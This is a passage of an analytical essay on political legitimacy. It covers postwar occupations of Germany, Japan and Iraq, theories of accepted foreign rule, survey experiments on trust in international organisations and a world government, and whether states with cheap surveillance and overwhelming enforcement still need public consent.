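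New generations do not seem to explain the whole change. According to German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in Attitudes toward National Socialism (1945–47)*, 68 per cent of people under 30 in the American-run areas thought in August 1947 that National Socialism was a good idea badly carried out, which was above the average. Those people were about 60 at most in 1978, so many of them had probably changed their minds.

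### Japan

The political scientist David Edelstein (2004) writes in *Occupational Hazards* that the United States occupied Japan almost alone, beginning with 450,000 troops. Few Americans knew Japanese, so the occupiers governed through the existing bureaucracy. They excluded about 200,000 people from public office but kept the emperor as a symbol.

In February 1946 the staff of General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation of Japan, rejected a Japanese government committee's draft constitution and wrote their own in about a week. Their draft placed sovereignty in the people, renounced war and gave women equal rights. The Japanese parliament debated it, amended it and passed it, and it took effect in May 1947. The occupation ended in April 1952, although the United States governed Okinawa until 1972 and still has bases in Japan.

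In May 1946 the newspaper *Mainichi* published a poll on Japan's draft constitution in which 85 per cent of respondents approved of the emperor's new role as a symbol and 70 per cent approved of the clause renouncing war. This is weak evidence of acceptance, because the paper had questioned mainly educated people and American censors did not let the press report that Americans had written the draft. Japanese people learned more about the constitution's origin in the 1950s, and no government managed to amend it in its first 75 years. However, an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of parliament and then a referendum, so a large minority can block one.

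Repeated surveys of what Japanese scholars call the national character are more informative. Interviewers asked whether, if the country has good leaders, it is better for people to leave things to them than to argue among themselves. About 43 per cent agreed in 1953 and about 23 per cent in 1973, though the figure rose again later in the 1970s. The question is about the habit of deference that the occupation wanted to change, but it does not mention the constitution.

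Until 1947 Japanese leftists and liberals commonly regarded the American occupation forces as an army of liberation, in the words of the historian John Dower, whom Edelstein quotes. Many Japanese grew disillusioned as the Americans turned to fighting communism, purged communist officials and put less weight on democratic reform. In 1960 huge crowds protested against a new security treaty with the United States, and the prime minister resigned. Many of the protesters saw themselves as defending the constitution that Americans had written.

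### Iraq

After invading Iraq in March 2003, the United States and its allies governed it through a Coalition Provisional Authority led by the American diplomat Paul Bremer. He dissolved the army and barred senior members of Saddam Hussein's Ba'ath party from public jobs. The coalition formally returned sovereignty on 28 June 2004, but about 150,000 foreign troops stayed.

People can welcome the end of a regime without accepting the power that ended it. When Gallup interviewed nearly 3,500 Iraqis in the spring of 2004, 61 per cent thought that getting rid of Saddam had been worth the hardships. But 71 per cent saw the coalition forces mostly as occupiers, and 57 per cent wanted them to leave within a few months.

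Iraqis could back new institutions while rejecting the occupiers. In October 2005 about 79 per cent of voters approved a constitution. But more than two-thirds of voters in each of two mainly Sunni Arab provinces rejected it, and the same result in a third province would have defeated it. Many of the Iraqis who lost their posts under the occupation joined the insurgency. In Germany, American denazification had also removed many officials, but the Americans had largely abandoned it by 1949, when they wanted West Germany to rebuild quickly.

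### Hechter on fair and effective rule

The sociologist Michael Hechter argues in *Legitimating Alien Rule* that outsiders can win acceptance to the extent that they govern effectively and fairly. Effective rulers give people access to a growing economy and ample public services suited to their culture. Fair rulers follow just procedures, such as applying the same rules to everyone. Hechter disagrees with nationalists who think people always prefer to be governed by their own kind. The occupation of Iraq is consistent with both his theory and most rival theories, since the coalition could not keep the streets safe or the electricity on.

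Medieval Genoa is one of his more favourable cases. From the 1190s its feuding families hired an outsider, called a *podestà*, to govern the city for a year at a time. He had no local relatives to favour, which made him more trustworthy than any Genoese. But the Genoese chose him, paid him and sent him home, so he was closer to a hired manager than to a conqueror.

The Chinese Maritime Customs Service is harder to classify. Foreigners, mostly British, ran it on behalf of the Chinese government from 1854. From its founding until its collapse in 1952, it delivered a third to a half of the revenue that China's central authorities collected, according to Hans van de Ven's *Breaking with the Past*. It also built lighthouses and managed harbours. Even Chinese historians who associate it with imperialism praise its lack of corruption, van de Ven says in Columbia University Press's *Hans van de Ven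 on the Chinese Maritime Customs Service*.

Hechter can point to that praise as evidence that foreigners who govern honestly earn respect. But the customs officers worked for the Chinese state and did a limited job, leaving the rest of the government to Chinese officials. They also operated under treaties that Britain and other powers had forced on China, and China had pledged the revenue to its international obligations, as Chang and Kao (2024) note. A Chinese merchant could think the customs officers honest and still object to paying for his country's defeats. Their authority resembled the limited authority that Raz would give to a good drug regulator, and respect for it is weak evidence about whether people would accept foreigners as their government.

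Hechter compares Taiwan, which Japan took from China in 1895, with Korea, which Japan annexed in 1910. Japan governed both until 1945. Hechter argues that resistance needs willing participants and a popular demand for self-rule. More people join when a foreign ruler strips the local elite of its authority and offers it few reasons to cooperate, and demand falls when the ruler is fair and effective. His evidence suggests that resistance was strongest early in each occupation, and weaker where local elites had better opportunities and the government was fairer. In Korea, where Japan had displaced a royal court and a proud class of officials, around a million or more people joined demonstrations for independence in 1919. Japanese forces killed many demonstrators, and the colonial government then relaxed its rule somewhat.

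Treating this as evidence of acceptance has two problems. Korea had been a kingdom for centuries, while Taiwan had been a separate Chinese province only since the 1880s, so Koreans had a stronger national claim to defend however fairly Japan ruled them. Low resistance also has several possible causes, including fear. The Japanese army fought for years to subdue Taiwan, and *Statebuilding by Imposition* studies the colony as a case of how rulers can impose an effective state on people who resist. Many Taiwanese did come to remember Japanese rule fairly kindly, but partly because they compared it with the rule of the Chinese Nationalists, whose troops killed thousands of them in 1947 after taking over the island.

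### Edelstein's comparison of occupations

Edelstein looked for patterns across 24 occupations since 1815, from the allied occupation of France after Napoleon's defeat to Israel's occupation of southern Lebanon. He counted seven successes, four mixed results and thirteen failures. Six of the seven successes began around the end of the Second World War.

He argues that an occupation usually has to be long to work, but a long occupation provokes nationalist resistance and tires the occupier. He finds that the occupier can gain time if people need help rebuilding after a destructive war, if they share an enemy with the occupier, or if the occupier makes a believable promise to leave.

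| Condition | Cases | Success | Mixed | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People wanted help rebuilding | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| People partly wanted help | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| People did not want help | 13 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Shared external threat | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| No shared threat | 11 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Threat from groups inside the country | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Believable promise to leave | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
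| Partly believable promise | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| No believable promise | 12 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

A shared external threat is the best predictor of whether an occupation succeeds. The American official John McCloy recalled that Americans could "do no wrong" in West Berlin, next to the Soviet forces. People elsewhere in West Germany were more inclined to criticise them. Occupiers never fully succeeded without a believable promise to leave. Between 1882 and 1907 the British government announced nearly 120 times that it meant to leave Egypt, but it did not fully leave until 1954.

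Edelstein also doubts that people judge an occupation by its origin or by international norms. He thinks that an occupation that provides security and improves people's lives will come to seem legitimate, and that a badly run one will lose whatever approval it began with. Dower, by contrast, argues that Japan's occupation went smoothly partly because other countries and the Japanese themselves thought it justified after Japan's aggression. The Japanese case cannot settle this disagreement, since the occupation had both a widely accepted justification and good results.

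The table uses Edelstein's definition of success, which is whether the occupier secured its own interests at a reasonable cost, so it does not show whether people accepted the occupation. He counts the Soviet occupation of North Korea as a success because the country stayed in the communist bloc. He also counts Okinawa as a success, although people there resisted, mostly passively. He counts the Rhineland after the First World War as a failure, although American soldiers who expected hatred there found very little. Germans tolerated the occupation, but the occupying powers fell out with one another and Germany became a threat again.

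### Why Germany and Japan were unusual

West Germany and Japan had several advantages. Both were industrial countries with experienced civil servants, and before the dictatorship or the military took over, both had elected parliaments. An occupier in Haiti or Iraq could not rely on the same institutions. Japan also paid twice as much towards the occupation as it received in American aid.

In East Germany, a capable state and an educated population were not enough to win acceptance for an imposed government. East Germans shared a language, a history and a tradition of administration with West Germans, and the Soviet Union installed their government while the Western Allies occupied West Germany. Workers rose against it in 1953, and Soviet troops put the revolt down. About 2.7 million people left for the West before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. In the first free election, in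 March 1990, the parties that wanted rapid unification with West Germany won. The two Germanies differed in elections, living standards and whether people feared or welcomed the occupier, among other things, so comparing them cannot show which difference was decisive.

West Germany and Japan also had the advantage of rapid growth. West Germany's economy grew by about 8 per cent a year in the 1950s, and Japan's grew even faster in the 1960s. This probably explains much of the early support, which Almond and Verba found depended heavily on results. It explains less of the later support, since support in Germany also spread among people who had gained little from growth, and pride in the Basic Law survived the economic troubles after 1990. A government may need good results to last until people become attached to its institutions. This is hard to test because West Germany had no long slump in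 its first two decades.

Edelstein's figures also cannot separate the effects of his three conditions. All seven cases with a shared external threat came at the start of the Cold War, and most of the successful ones also had a population that wanted help and an occupier whose promise to leave was at least partly believable. Of the two occupations that met the other two conditions without a shared threat, France from 1815 succeeded and Germany from 1918 failed. Edelstein adds that success also affects these conditions, because people are more likely to trust an occupier's promises, and to see its enemies as theirs, when the occupation is already going well. Conradt mentions another influence, that most Germans after 1945 saw no plausible alternative to the new democracy, since the Nazis had led them to ruin and they could see communism across the border.

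### What people accepted

In West Germany and Japan, lasting support went mainly to institutions that local people ran, though the occupiers had some support too. In the first year or so after the war, about 55 per cent of Germans in the American zone said the occupation was not a humiliation, and about 35 per cent said it was, according to German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion (1945–47)*. But tolerating a temporary occupation is different from accepting it as one's government. By the time most West Germans had a good opinion of the Basic Law, they had been electing their own leaders for more than twenty years. In 1969 they saw the chancellorship pass peacefully from the Christian Democrats to another party for the first time, which gave them better reason to trust the constitution than anything an occupier could have told them.

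The promise to leave may therefore have given people a reason not to resist and, when the occupier kept it, allowed them to make the institutions their own. Hechter's fair and effective administrator might do as well without leaving, but Germany and Japan are not evidence for that, because American government there was temporary. Edelstein's study is not evidence for it either, because he counts a foreign power as an occupier only if it intends from the beginning to leave, which excludes annexations and most colonies. His closest cases are the twelve occupations in which people had no good reason to believe the occupier would go.

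Most colonial rulers did not plan to leave soon, but nearly all of them eventually left, often after a revolt. Permanent foreign rule may have succeeded more often than this record suggests, because people stop calling rulers foreign once they have accepted them. People no longer think of the Normans as occupiers of England, for example. But the Normans ruled without consulting the English, and they took generations to become English, during which they lived among the people they ruled, married them and came to speak their language.

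## Whether people judge international bodies by procedures or by results

Few people ever deal with the International Monetary Fund, but most will tell a pollster how much confidence they have in it. In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked people in 35 countries about the United Nations, and a median of 58 per cent viewed it favourably and 31 per cent unfavourably. *Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) found that such views vary between countries, organisations and years but show no general decline.

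These polls measure sociological legitimacy but do not explain why people approve. To find out, political scientists run survey experiments, in which they give randomly chosen groups different information about an institution and then ask everyone the same question. Because the groups are random, a difference in their answers that is too big to be luck must come from the information.

### Procedures against results

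Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, ran an experiment in autumn 2016 with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. A control group rated its confidence in the UN and the IMF from 0 to 10. Six other groups, each of about 820 people, first read a sentence that credited the organisation with one good quality, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. Three of the qualities concerned procedure and three concerned results.

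| Quality | Type | Rise in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strengthens democracy within countries | Results | 0.53 |
| Makes decisions efficiently | Procedure | 0.46 |
| Makes decisions openly | Procedure | 0.43 |
| Spreads benefits equally | Results | 0.38 |
| Solves problems effectively | Results | 0.37 |
| Gives an equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.26 |

Confidence rose by an average of 0.43 points for results and 0.38 for procedure, so neither was clearly more important. The largest rise was about the same size as the control group's gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF. It came from a result, but that result was more democracy at home, so it is little evidence that prosperity alone would win people over. An equal say had the smallest effect. The ranking may depend on the wording, though, since each quality got only one sentence.

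Dellmuth and colleagues think the effects are probably larger in real life than in an experiment, because people repeatedly hear about an institution's good qualities. But people also hear from its critics, which could cancel the effect.

The effects also varied by subject. All the sentences about the IMF's handling of the economy raised confidence except the one about an equal say. On military conflict, only the two sentences about democracy had a detectable effect, and on climate change none did. Stockholm University's *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations* suggests that people may trust the UN's climate body simply because it addresses climate change, whereas the IMF's aims are more controversial.

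Since each group read about only one quality, the experiment could not show whether good results make up for a bad procedure. Later experiments in Germany and the United Kingdom, with 3,000 people in each country, tested this using agreements to cut cross-border air pollution. Telling people to expect good results hardly changed how they judged the procedure, but people were less willing to accept poor results when the procedure was also poor. People who have grown up without elections might respond differently.

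### Giving an institution more power

Many politicians assume that voters turn against an international body as it gains power over their country. Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding of How International Pooling of Authority*, tested this in February 2016 on 1,600 Germans and 1,600 Americans. Respondents read about a "Global Climate Conference" of some 190 countries that negotiates cuts in emissions. The versions differed in whether the conference decided by consensus or by majority, and whether its decisions needed the national legislature's approval or took effect automatically. Respondents rated whether the conference serves an important role in society and whether it should go on making decisions.

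Respondents in both countries understood that automatic decisions left their government with less control, yet they did not rate the more powerful conference significantly lower. Anderson and colleagues conclude that governments have more room to share power than they think, but the margins of error are too wide to give much confidence in that conclusion. Compared with the weakest version of the conference, the share of Germans who said that the strongest version served an important role could have been anywhere from 3 percentage points higher to 15 points lower. For Americans the range was from 13 points higher to 5 lower. The results therefore don't rule out a drop large enough to worry a government.

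*Communication about Authority and Purpose* (Dellmuth and Tallberg 2023) describes an experiment in the same two countries that had a different result. Respondents judged organisations whose powers, aims, procedures and performance varied at random, which let researchers compare the effects of each. People had less confidence in organisations with extensive authority over their members, and less in an organisation that promoted free trade than in one that kept the peace. But information about procedures and performance had larger effects than information about authority or aims.

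The focus on climate change may explain part of the disagreement. In the German and American experiment on the climate conference, people who worried about the climate approved of the conference more, whatever its powers. An organisation with a less popular purpose might lose more support by gaining power. People also accept majority voting more easily in a conference they have just read about than in an institution that has already outvoted their country.

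Anderson and colleagues also asked people whether they thought the conference was democratic, and why. Of the 1,591 who called it democratic, 65 per cent cited its voting rule. Among the 872 who called it undemocratic, the most common reason was that some of the participating countries are themselves undemocratic. Buchanan and Keohane make a similar objection, that a dictator's consent cannot make an institution legitimate.

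### Three descriptions of a world government

In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli (2024) asked roughly 42,000 people in 17 countries whether they would support a world government. They ran their main surveys online between 2018 and 2021. One randomly chosen group read no description of the government. A second read that it would be democratic, with free elections or other ways for citizens to take part. A third read that it would have "the right and the power" to deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. Another group read both descriptions. Respondents chose from six answers ranging from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no neutral option.

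| Description of the world government | Support, countries weighted equally | Support, weighted by population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |

In the first row, if every country counts equally, a majority opposes a world government whose features aren't described, but if every person counts equally, a majority supports it, mainly because the sample includes India and China. Votes in the UN General Assembly have long raised the same problem.

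With countries weighted equally, each description raised support by almost 20 points, but combining them added only 2 or 3 points more. If people were adding up separate merits, one would expect the second description to add more. A better explanation may be that many people hear "world government" and imagine a global dictator, as Kant did, and that either description is enough to dispel that image. Ghassim and Pauli had expected this fear to produce a majority against a world government with no description, and 11 of the 17 countries did reject it.

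Support for the fully described version ranged from 75 to 82 per cent in seven countries as different as Egypt, South Korea and Hungary. It was lower in Russia, at 56 per cent, and Argentina, at 58 per cent. The United States was the only country where a majority, 55 per cent, opposed it, and 70 per cent of Americans opposed the undescribed version. Nearly a third of the Americans surveyed gave no opinion. Support was generally higher in countries that are populous, poor, weak or unfree. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people in such countries hope to gain influence or rights, and that Americans fear losing their privileged position. But 17 countries are too few to separate these causes, because rich countries are often free as well.

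Much of the support is mild. Of the 69 per cent in favour of the fully described version, 28 points came from people who only "somewhat" supported it, and 17 from people who supported it strongly. The descriptions also mentioned only attractive features. Support would probably have been lower for a world government that could raise the respondent's taxes or overrule a law that her own parliament had passed. People may also say what they think sounds generous, although the evidence for this is weak. In *Public international redistribution in high income countries* (2025), Fabre and colleagues tested for this in the United States and four Western European countries, using a climate scheme that would cost those countries money. They asked people only how many policies on a list they supported, so that nobody had to admit to opposing the scheme, and found no sign that people exaggerated their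 support.

Ghassim, in *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*, found that most people in the same 17 countries do not regard global governance as highly undemocratic. Scholars have complained about a democratic deficit for decades, so the public either disagrees with them or has not thought much about the matter.

People also trust some outside powers more than others to make rules for them. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate artificial intelligence effectively. The median share expressing trust was 55 per cent for their own country, 53 per cent for the European Union, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. People trusted the United States and China least, although those two countries lead in AI. Several of the 25 countries belong to the EU, which raises its figure, and Pew asked about existing powers, not about a new world body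 for AI.

### Borrowed opinions

All these answers may reflect people's approval of their national institutions or leaders rather than a judgement of the international body's procedures or results. Someone who knows almost nothing about the IMF can still give it a score out of ten based on whether she trusts her own government, which sends ministers to it, or on what a politician she likes has said about it.

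There is good evidence for the second shortcut. In the conclusion of their book, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) report that citizens change their opinion of international organisations when elites publicly endorse or criticise them, though more in some conditions than in others. These elites include party politicians, officials, business leaders, journalists, academics and campaigners.

Dellmuth, Scholte and colleagues (2022), in *The Elite–Citizen Gap in International Organization Legitimacy*, compared elites with the general public in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. They asked both groups how much confidence they had in the UN, the IMF, the World Bank, the WTO, the World Health Organization and the International Criminal Court. Elites had more confidence than the public in all six organizations, and in every country except the Philippines. This is partly because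 elites tend to be better off, to identify more with the world beyond their country and to trust their national institutions more.

Elites know more about these organisations, so they might rely less on shortcuts. For *Explaining Elite Perceptions of Legitimacy in Global Governance* (2019), Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg surveyed 728 of them in 2017 and 2018 about the IMF, the UN climate convention and the Security Council. In a 2021 article from this research, they conclude that elites' confidence depends on how satisfied they are with an organisation's democracy, effectiveness and fairness. But the survey was not an experiment, and an official who already likes the IMF may call it fair for that reason.

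The same doubt applies to Anderson and colleagues' defence of ordinary citizens. They reason that if people were guessing, their ratings of the climate conference would not be related to their views of its procedures and effectiveness. The ratings were related to those views, but a general liking for the conference would also produce that pattern. Their stronger evidence is that respondents noticed how much control their country was losing. However, these respondents had just read a description, answered questions to check that they understood it, and studied a flow chart, while voters who hear about a climate summit on the news get no such help.

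The two readings can be reconciled. A single sentence about the IMF changed people's confidence by up to half a point, which suggests that many people care about procedures and results but know few facts about either. Ordinarily, politicians and journalists supply those facts. A government that always blames the WTO for factory closures can lower its citizens' opinion of the WTO's results without changing how much they care about results.

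### Approval and the right to rule

Most of these surveys measure confidence, which is not quite the same as believing that someone has a right to rule. Anderson and colleagues point out that a person could have been confident that Stalin's regime would do what it set out to do, yet not have thought its power legitimate. Dellmuth and colleagues defend the measure, arguing that words like "fair" or "effective" would build one source of legitimacy into the question. Neither team asked whether people would accept a ruling that went against them, which would come closer to measuring content-independent reasons for obeying. An experiment could tell respondents that a trade panel had decided against their country and ask whether their government should comply anyway.

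Even a perfect measure of whether people believe an institution is legitimate would not show that they are right. Bernard Williams's test for whether a ruler has produced the public's acceptance also matters here, because politicians who run international bodies shape opinion about them. If a minister praises a treaty she negotiated and then cites polls in its favour, those polls partly reflect her own praise.

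Surveys are more useful for testing the factual claims inside theories of legitimacy. The experiment in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States gives some support to Buchanan and Keohane's mixed standard, because people responded to openness, effectiveness and fairness, and no single quality dominated. It would be harder to win support for a standard based only on results or only on an equal vote. The mixed standard therefore seems workable, although it could still give the wrong answer about legitimacy.

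Supporting a world government in a poll is also not the same as consenting to one. Ghassim and Pauli argue that reformers have a strong popular mandate, but their respondents had not heard a campaign against the idea, lost nothing by clicking "support", and were not told who would write the constitution or whether their country could leave. A mandate would require a vote after both sides had made their case, and a global majority could not give it on behalf of Americans, most of whom said no.

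## Whether legitimacy still matters when enforcement is overwhelming

A ruler who could catch and punish every breach of a rule might not care what his subjects thought of him. Forced obedience would not give him a right to rule, so his subjects could still ask whether he had one, but the answer might not affect whether he stayed in power.

### Fear, interest and duty

Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* builds on Weber to distinguish three reasons for following a rule. A fishing captain may stay out of a closed area because a patrol ship would arrest him, because he expects bigger catches once the fish recover, or because he thinks the fisheries commission is entitled to close it. Hurd calls these coercion, self-interest and legitimacy, using "legitimacy" in the sociological sense. The captain stays out in all three cases, so a high rate of compliance does not show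 why people comply.

A captain who obeys a fishing ban only out of fear will start fishing if the patrol ship leaves, and one who obeys only out of self-interest will start if the price of fish doubles. Hurd therefore expects a ruler who relies on coercion to spend enormous sums on surveillance and still get little obedience when nobody is looking. Coercion also breeds resentment, so each use of it makes people less likely to comply without it next time. He thinks regimes founded on force tend either to collapse or to replace some of the force with practices that people accept.

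Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, argue that governments without legitimacy have to spend more on monitoring and enforcement. How much more depends partly on the cost of monitoring, which computers have greatly reduced.

Hurd's own evidence comes from relations between states, where enforcement is weak. He argues that governments mostly take one another's sovereignty for granted, which fear and self-interest do not explain well. In a later book he also cited the sanctions that the UN Security Council imposed on Libya in 1992 over the Lockerbie bombing. Libya argued that the sanctions were unfair by the Council's own principles, and in 1998 African governments announced that they would stop observing them. The political scientist Wong, reviewing the book, was not convinced that Libya's arguments ended the sanctions, since economic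 sanctions tend to weaken over time anyway.

### What makes people obey the law

Research on ordinary citizens is clearer. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) reviews several decades of this research, including Tyler's own. In 1984 his interviewers telephoned 1,575 people in Chicago and asked how they viewed the police and courts and how far they obeyed the law. A year later they called 804 of them again. People who thought the authorities legitimate were more likely to obey the law, and their view of the authorities depended mainly on whether procedures were fair.

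Fear of punishment also makes people comply, but less than most people think. Tyler reports that people respond most to the likelihood of punishment, then to its speed, and least to its severity. In a study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use. A risk of punishment below around 30 per cent may have little or no effect, and the risk for minor offences is seldom close to that. Tyler and two co-authors (2015) concluded that belief in legitimacy predicts compliance "as well as or better than" concern about punishment.

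Punishment can also weaken people's own reasons for obeying. When some Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* reports experiments in which participants who approved of the punished act thought the authority less legitimate and were less willing to obey it. But Tyler cites a trial in which American police saturated high-crime areas after training in fair treatment, and crime fell while the police gained legitimacy.

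People may cooperate or comply for reasons other than legitimacy, which weakens the case for it. *Procedural justice and police legitimacy*, a systematic review of attempts to make policing fairer, found significant improvements in every outcome it covered except legitimacy. Fair treatment may make people more cooperative without changing what they think about the police's right to give orders. *Autonomy over authority* found that people who agree with laws are especially likely to comply with them, but agreeing with a law is different from accepting the authority that made it.

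Most of this research concerns places where people usually get away with breaking rules. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) included a condition with near-certain punishment. Participants moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and were told that the rule was to wait until it turned green. Those who waited gave up about half of what they could have earned. In one set of experiments, 55 per cent waited, although nobody was watching and breaking the rule hurt no one. When breaking it cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, 61 per cent waited.

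The researchers then added a chance of losing all the earnings from the task. At a 10 per cent chance, 62 per cent waited, and at 90 per cent, 78 per cent did. Someone who cared only about average earnings would always have broken the rule at 10 per cent and never at 90. So people obeyed much more than fear alone would predict when punishment was unlikely, and somewhat less when it was nearly certain. Still, among these conditions, compliance was highest when punishment was nearly certain. The stakes were also tiny, and the participants had no grievance against the people who made the rule.

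Gächter and colleagues also found that rule-breaking spreads. Participants who saw one other person jump the light were about eight percentage points less likely to wait, while seeing everyone wait made no clear difference. A ruler who can hide violations may therefore gain more obedience than punishment alone would produce.

### The arithmetic of inspection

Deterrence theory predicts that a person breaks a rule if the gain from doing so is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. A sense of duty can be added as a further cost of cheating. If *g* is the gain, *p* the probability of detection, *F* the penalty and *d* the value of the sense of duty, the person complies when

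*g* ≤ *pF* + *d*, or equivalently when *p* ≥ (*g* − *d*) / *F*.

Suppose an authority has banned a chemical that 100 factories could make in secret. Each would gain 10 by cheating and pay 50 if caught. If the owners feel no duty to obey, the authority must inspect at least 10/50 of the factories, or 20 per cent, to deter cheating. If they think the authority has a right to make the rule, and their sense of duty offsets 6 of the gain from cheating, it needs to inspect only 4/50, or 8 per cent. At a cost of 1 per inspection, the authority saves 12.

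If cameras and software made an inspection a hundred times cheaper, the authority would spend 0.20 without duty and 0.08 with it. Duty would save the same proportion as before, but that would amount to only 0.12. Even if people ignore any risk below 30 per cent, as Tyler's review suggests they may, inspecting 30 factories would cost only 0.30.

The change matters because a ruler usually has to earn that sense of duty by holding hearings, explaining decisions and sometimes giving way. Suppose this costs him 5. Treating people fairly then leaves him better off by 7 at the old price of inspection but worse off by 4.88 at the new one, so he will stop if he cares only about compliance at the lowest cost.

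Cheap inspection also leads to more mistakes. Suppose an inspector wrongly condemns one in twenty of the honest factories he visits. If he visits 20 honest factories, he punishes one owner on average. If he visits all 100 because inspection costs almost nothing, he punishes five. The ruler can bear this, but the owners who spent 50 to comply learn that obedience does not protect them. If too many honest owners are punished, the threat of punishment loses its effect, because owners expect to be punished whether or not they comply.

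### Evidence from surveillance states

The best evidence that monitoring can replace consent comes from China. In "AI-tocracy" (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched government purchases of facial-recognition systems with reports of unrest. Local governments bought more of these systems after unrest, and unrest later fell. Favourable weather normally increases unrest, but the increase was smaller in places that had already bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts also developed more software for commercial customers.

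Xu Xu's "To Repress or to Co-opt?" (2021) explains why surveillance could also change how a government treats people who do not oppose it. A dictator does not know who his serious opponents are, because they hide their views. He can reduce the risk of revolt by funding public goods such as schools and clinics, but much of that money goes to people who would never have rebelled. Once surveillance identifies the opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu compared Chinese counties that installed a digital surveillance system at different times. After a county installed the system, its government spent more on security, arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods. This finding gives reason to doubt that a powerful ruler will govern well to keep public support.

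Other countries show a similar pattern. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright reported in 2020 that 37 of the 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and that the survivors had used more digital repression on average. This is weaker evidence, because a rich and well-organised dictatorship is more likely both to survive and to buy the equipment.

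Surveillance has worked less well when many people rejected the same rule at once. In November 2022, crowds in many Chinese cities protested against the strict Covid controls. Police traced some of the protesters through their phones. The government still dropped most of the controls within weeks, though the virus was also spreading too fast to contain. UN investigators reported in March 2025 that Iran had used cameras, drones and a phone app to enforce compulsory headscarves. Many women in Tehran went out without one anyway, and in December 2024 the authorities put off enforcing a harsher law. They could identify the women but were apparently unwilling to punish so many of them.

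China's campaign against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang is the most extreme recent case of overwhelming enforcement. Police there use checkpoints, phone searches and software that flags people as suspicious, and by most estimates the government held a million or more people in camps. The government crushed open resistance, but even with that technology it needed a great many people willing to carry out the campaign. It advertised tens of thousands of new security jobs and sent more than a million officials to stay in the homes of local families.

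### Honest reports and willing work

The inspection calculation holds only if the authority knows what to look for. Suppose a factory owner discovers a chemical leaking into the groundwater. Repairs would cost 10, the penalty is 50, and an inspector has only a 4 per cent chance of noticing the leak. Fear of the penalty is worth 2, so the owner will report the leak only if duty is worth at least 8. More frequent inspections help little if inspectors don't know the leak is possible. Raising the penalty to 250 would make fear worth 10, but severity is the weakest part of deterrence, and an owner who faces ruin has more reason to hide the leak well.

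Rulers with plenty of force have made serious mistakes because people were afraid to tell them the truth. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated their harvests, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a computer system for hospitals to report unusual infections directly to Beijing. When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials kept cases out of the system, and police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues.

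A ruler can now measure harvests by satellite, so he depends less on honest reports than Mao did. He still needs them for anything nobody has thought to measure. An owner might report a leak without accepting the ruler's right to rule, perhaps to protect her neighbours or collect a reward, but she is unlikely to do so if she expects the police to blame her.

It is also hard for enforcers to check whether work is done well. Hurd thinks that coercion is poorly suited to jobs that need creativity or enthusiasm. In the laboratory study *Perceived Legitimacy and Motivation Effects of Authority* (2024), people behaved differently when researchers changed how authority was organised in a group, even though monetary incentives stayed the same. *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* describes a field experiment with 1,541 Ugandan farmers, in which some elected a leader who could punish members for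 not contributing to a common fund and others got a leader by lottery. Farmers contributed more under elected leaders, although they may also have chosen people who were better at the job.

A ruler can use rewards to get effort without being legitimate. Tyler and a colleague found that employees' job performance depended mainly on rewards, while obeying workplace rules depended on both rewards and punishments. Stalin's police locked the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in a prison design office, where he and other prisoners designed a successful bomber, and he regained his freedom in 1941. Force and rewards together can get creative work out of a few people whose results are easy to judge, but they work less well for thousands of nurses or teachers, whose best work mostly happens when nobody is checking.

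### Enforcers and heirs

Even overwhelming enforcement depends on inspectors and soldiers who obey orders. Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that a sultan might drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his guards by their opinion. Force cannot explain why the people who hold the weapons obey, so some of them must believe in the ruler or expect to gain from him.

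In *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority*, Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2015) studied how bystanders treat an enforcer. Participants playing citizens chose how much to give to a common fund. Another participant, the authority, could then single out a citizen for punishment, and the other citizens could help or hinder the authority. When they could see clearly what the authority did, they were more willing to help one who received a fixed salary than one who kept the fines, even though their own financial interests were the same in both cases. Hiding the decisions reduced support only for the salaried authority. An enforcer who openly profits from punishment therefore gets less help from the public and needs more officers.

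Dictatorships have sometimes ended when officers would not use force. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and perhaps twice as many informers in a country of 16 million, and it knew who the dissidents were. On 9 October 1989 around 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the troops and police nearby did not shoot. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to seize power, but commanders of a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed within three days.

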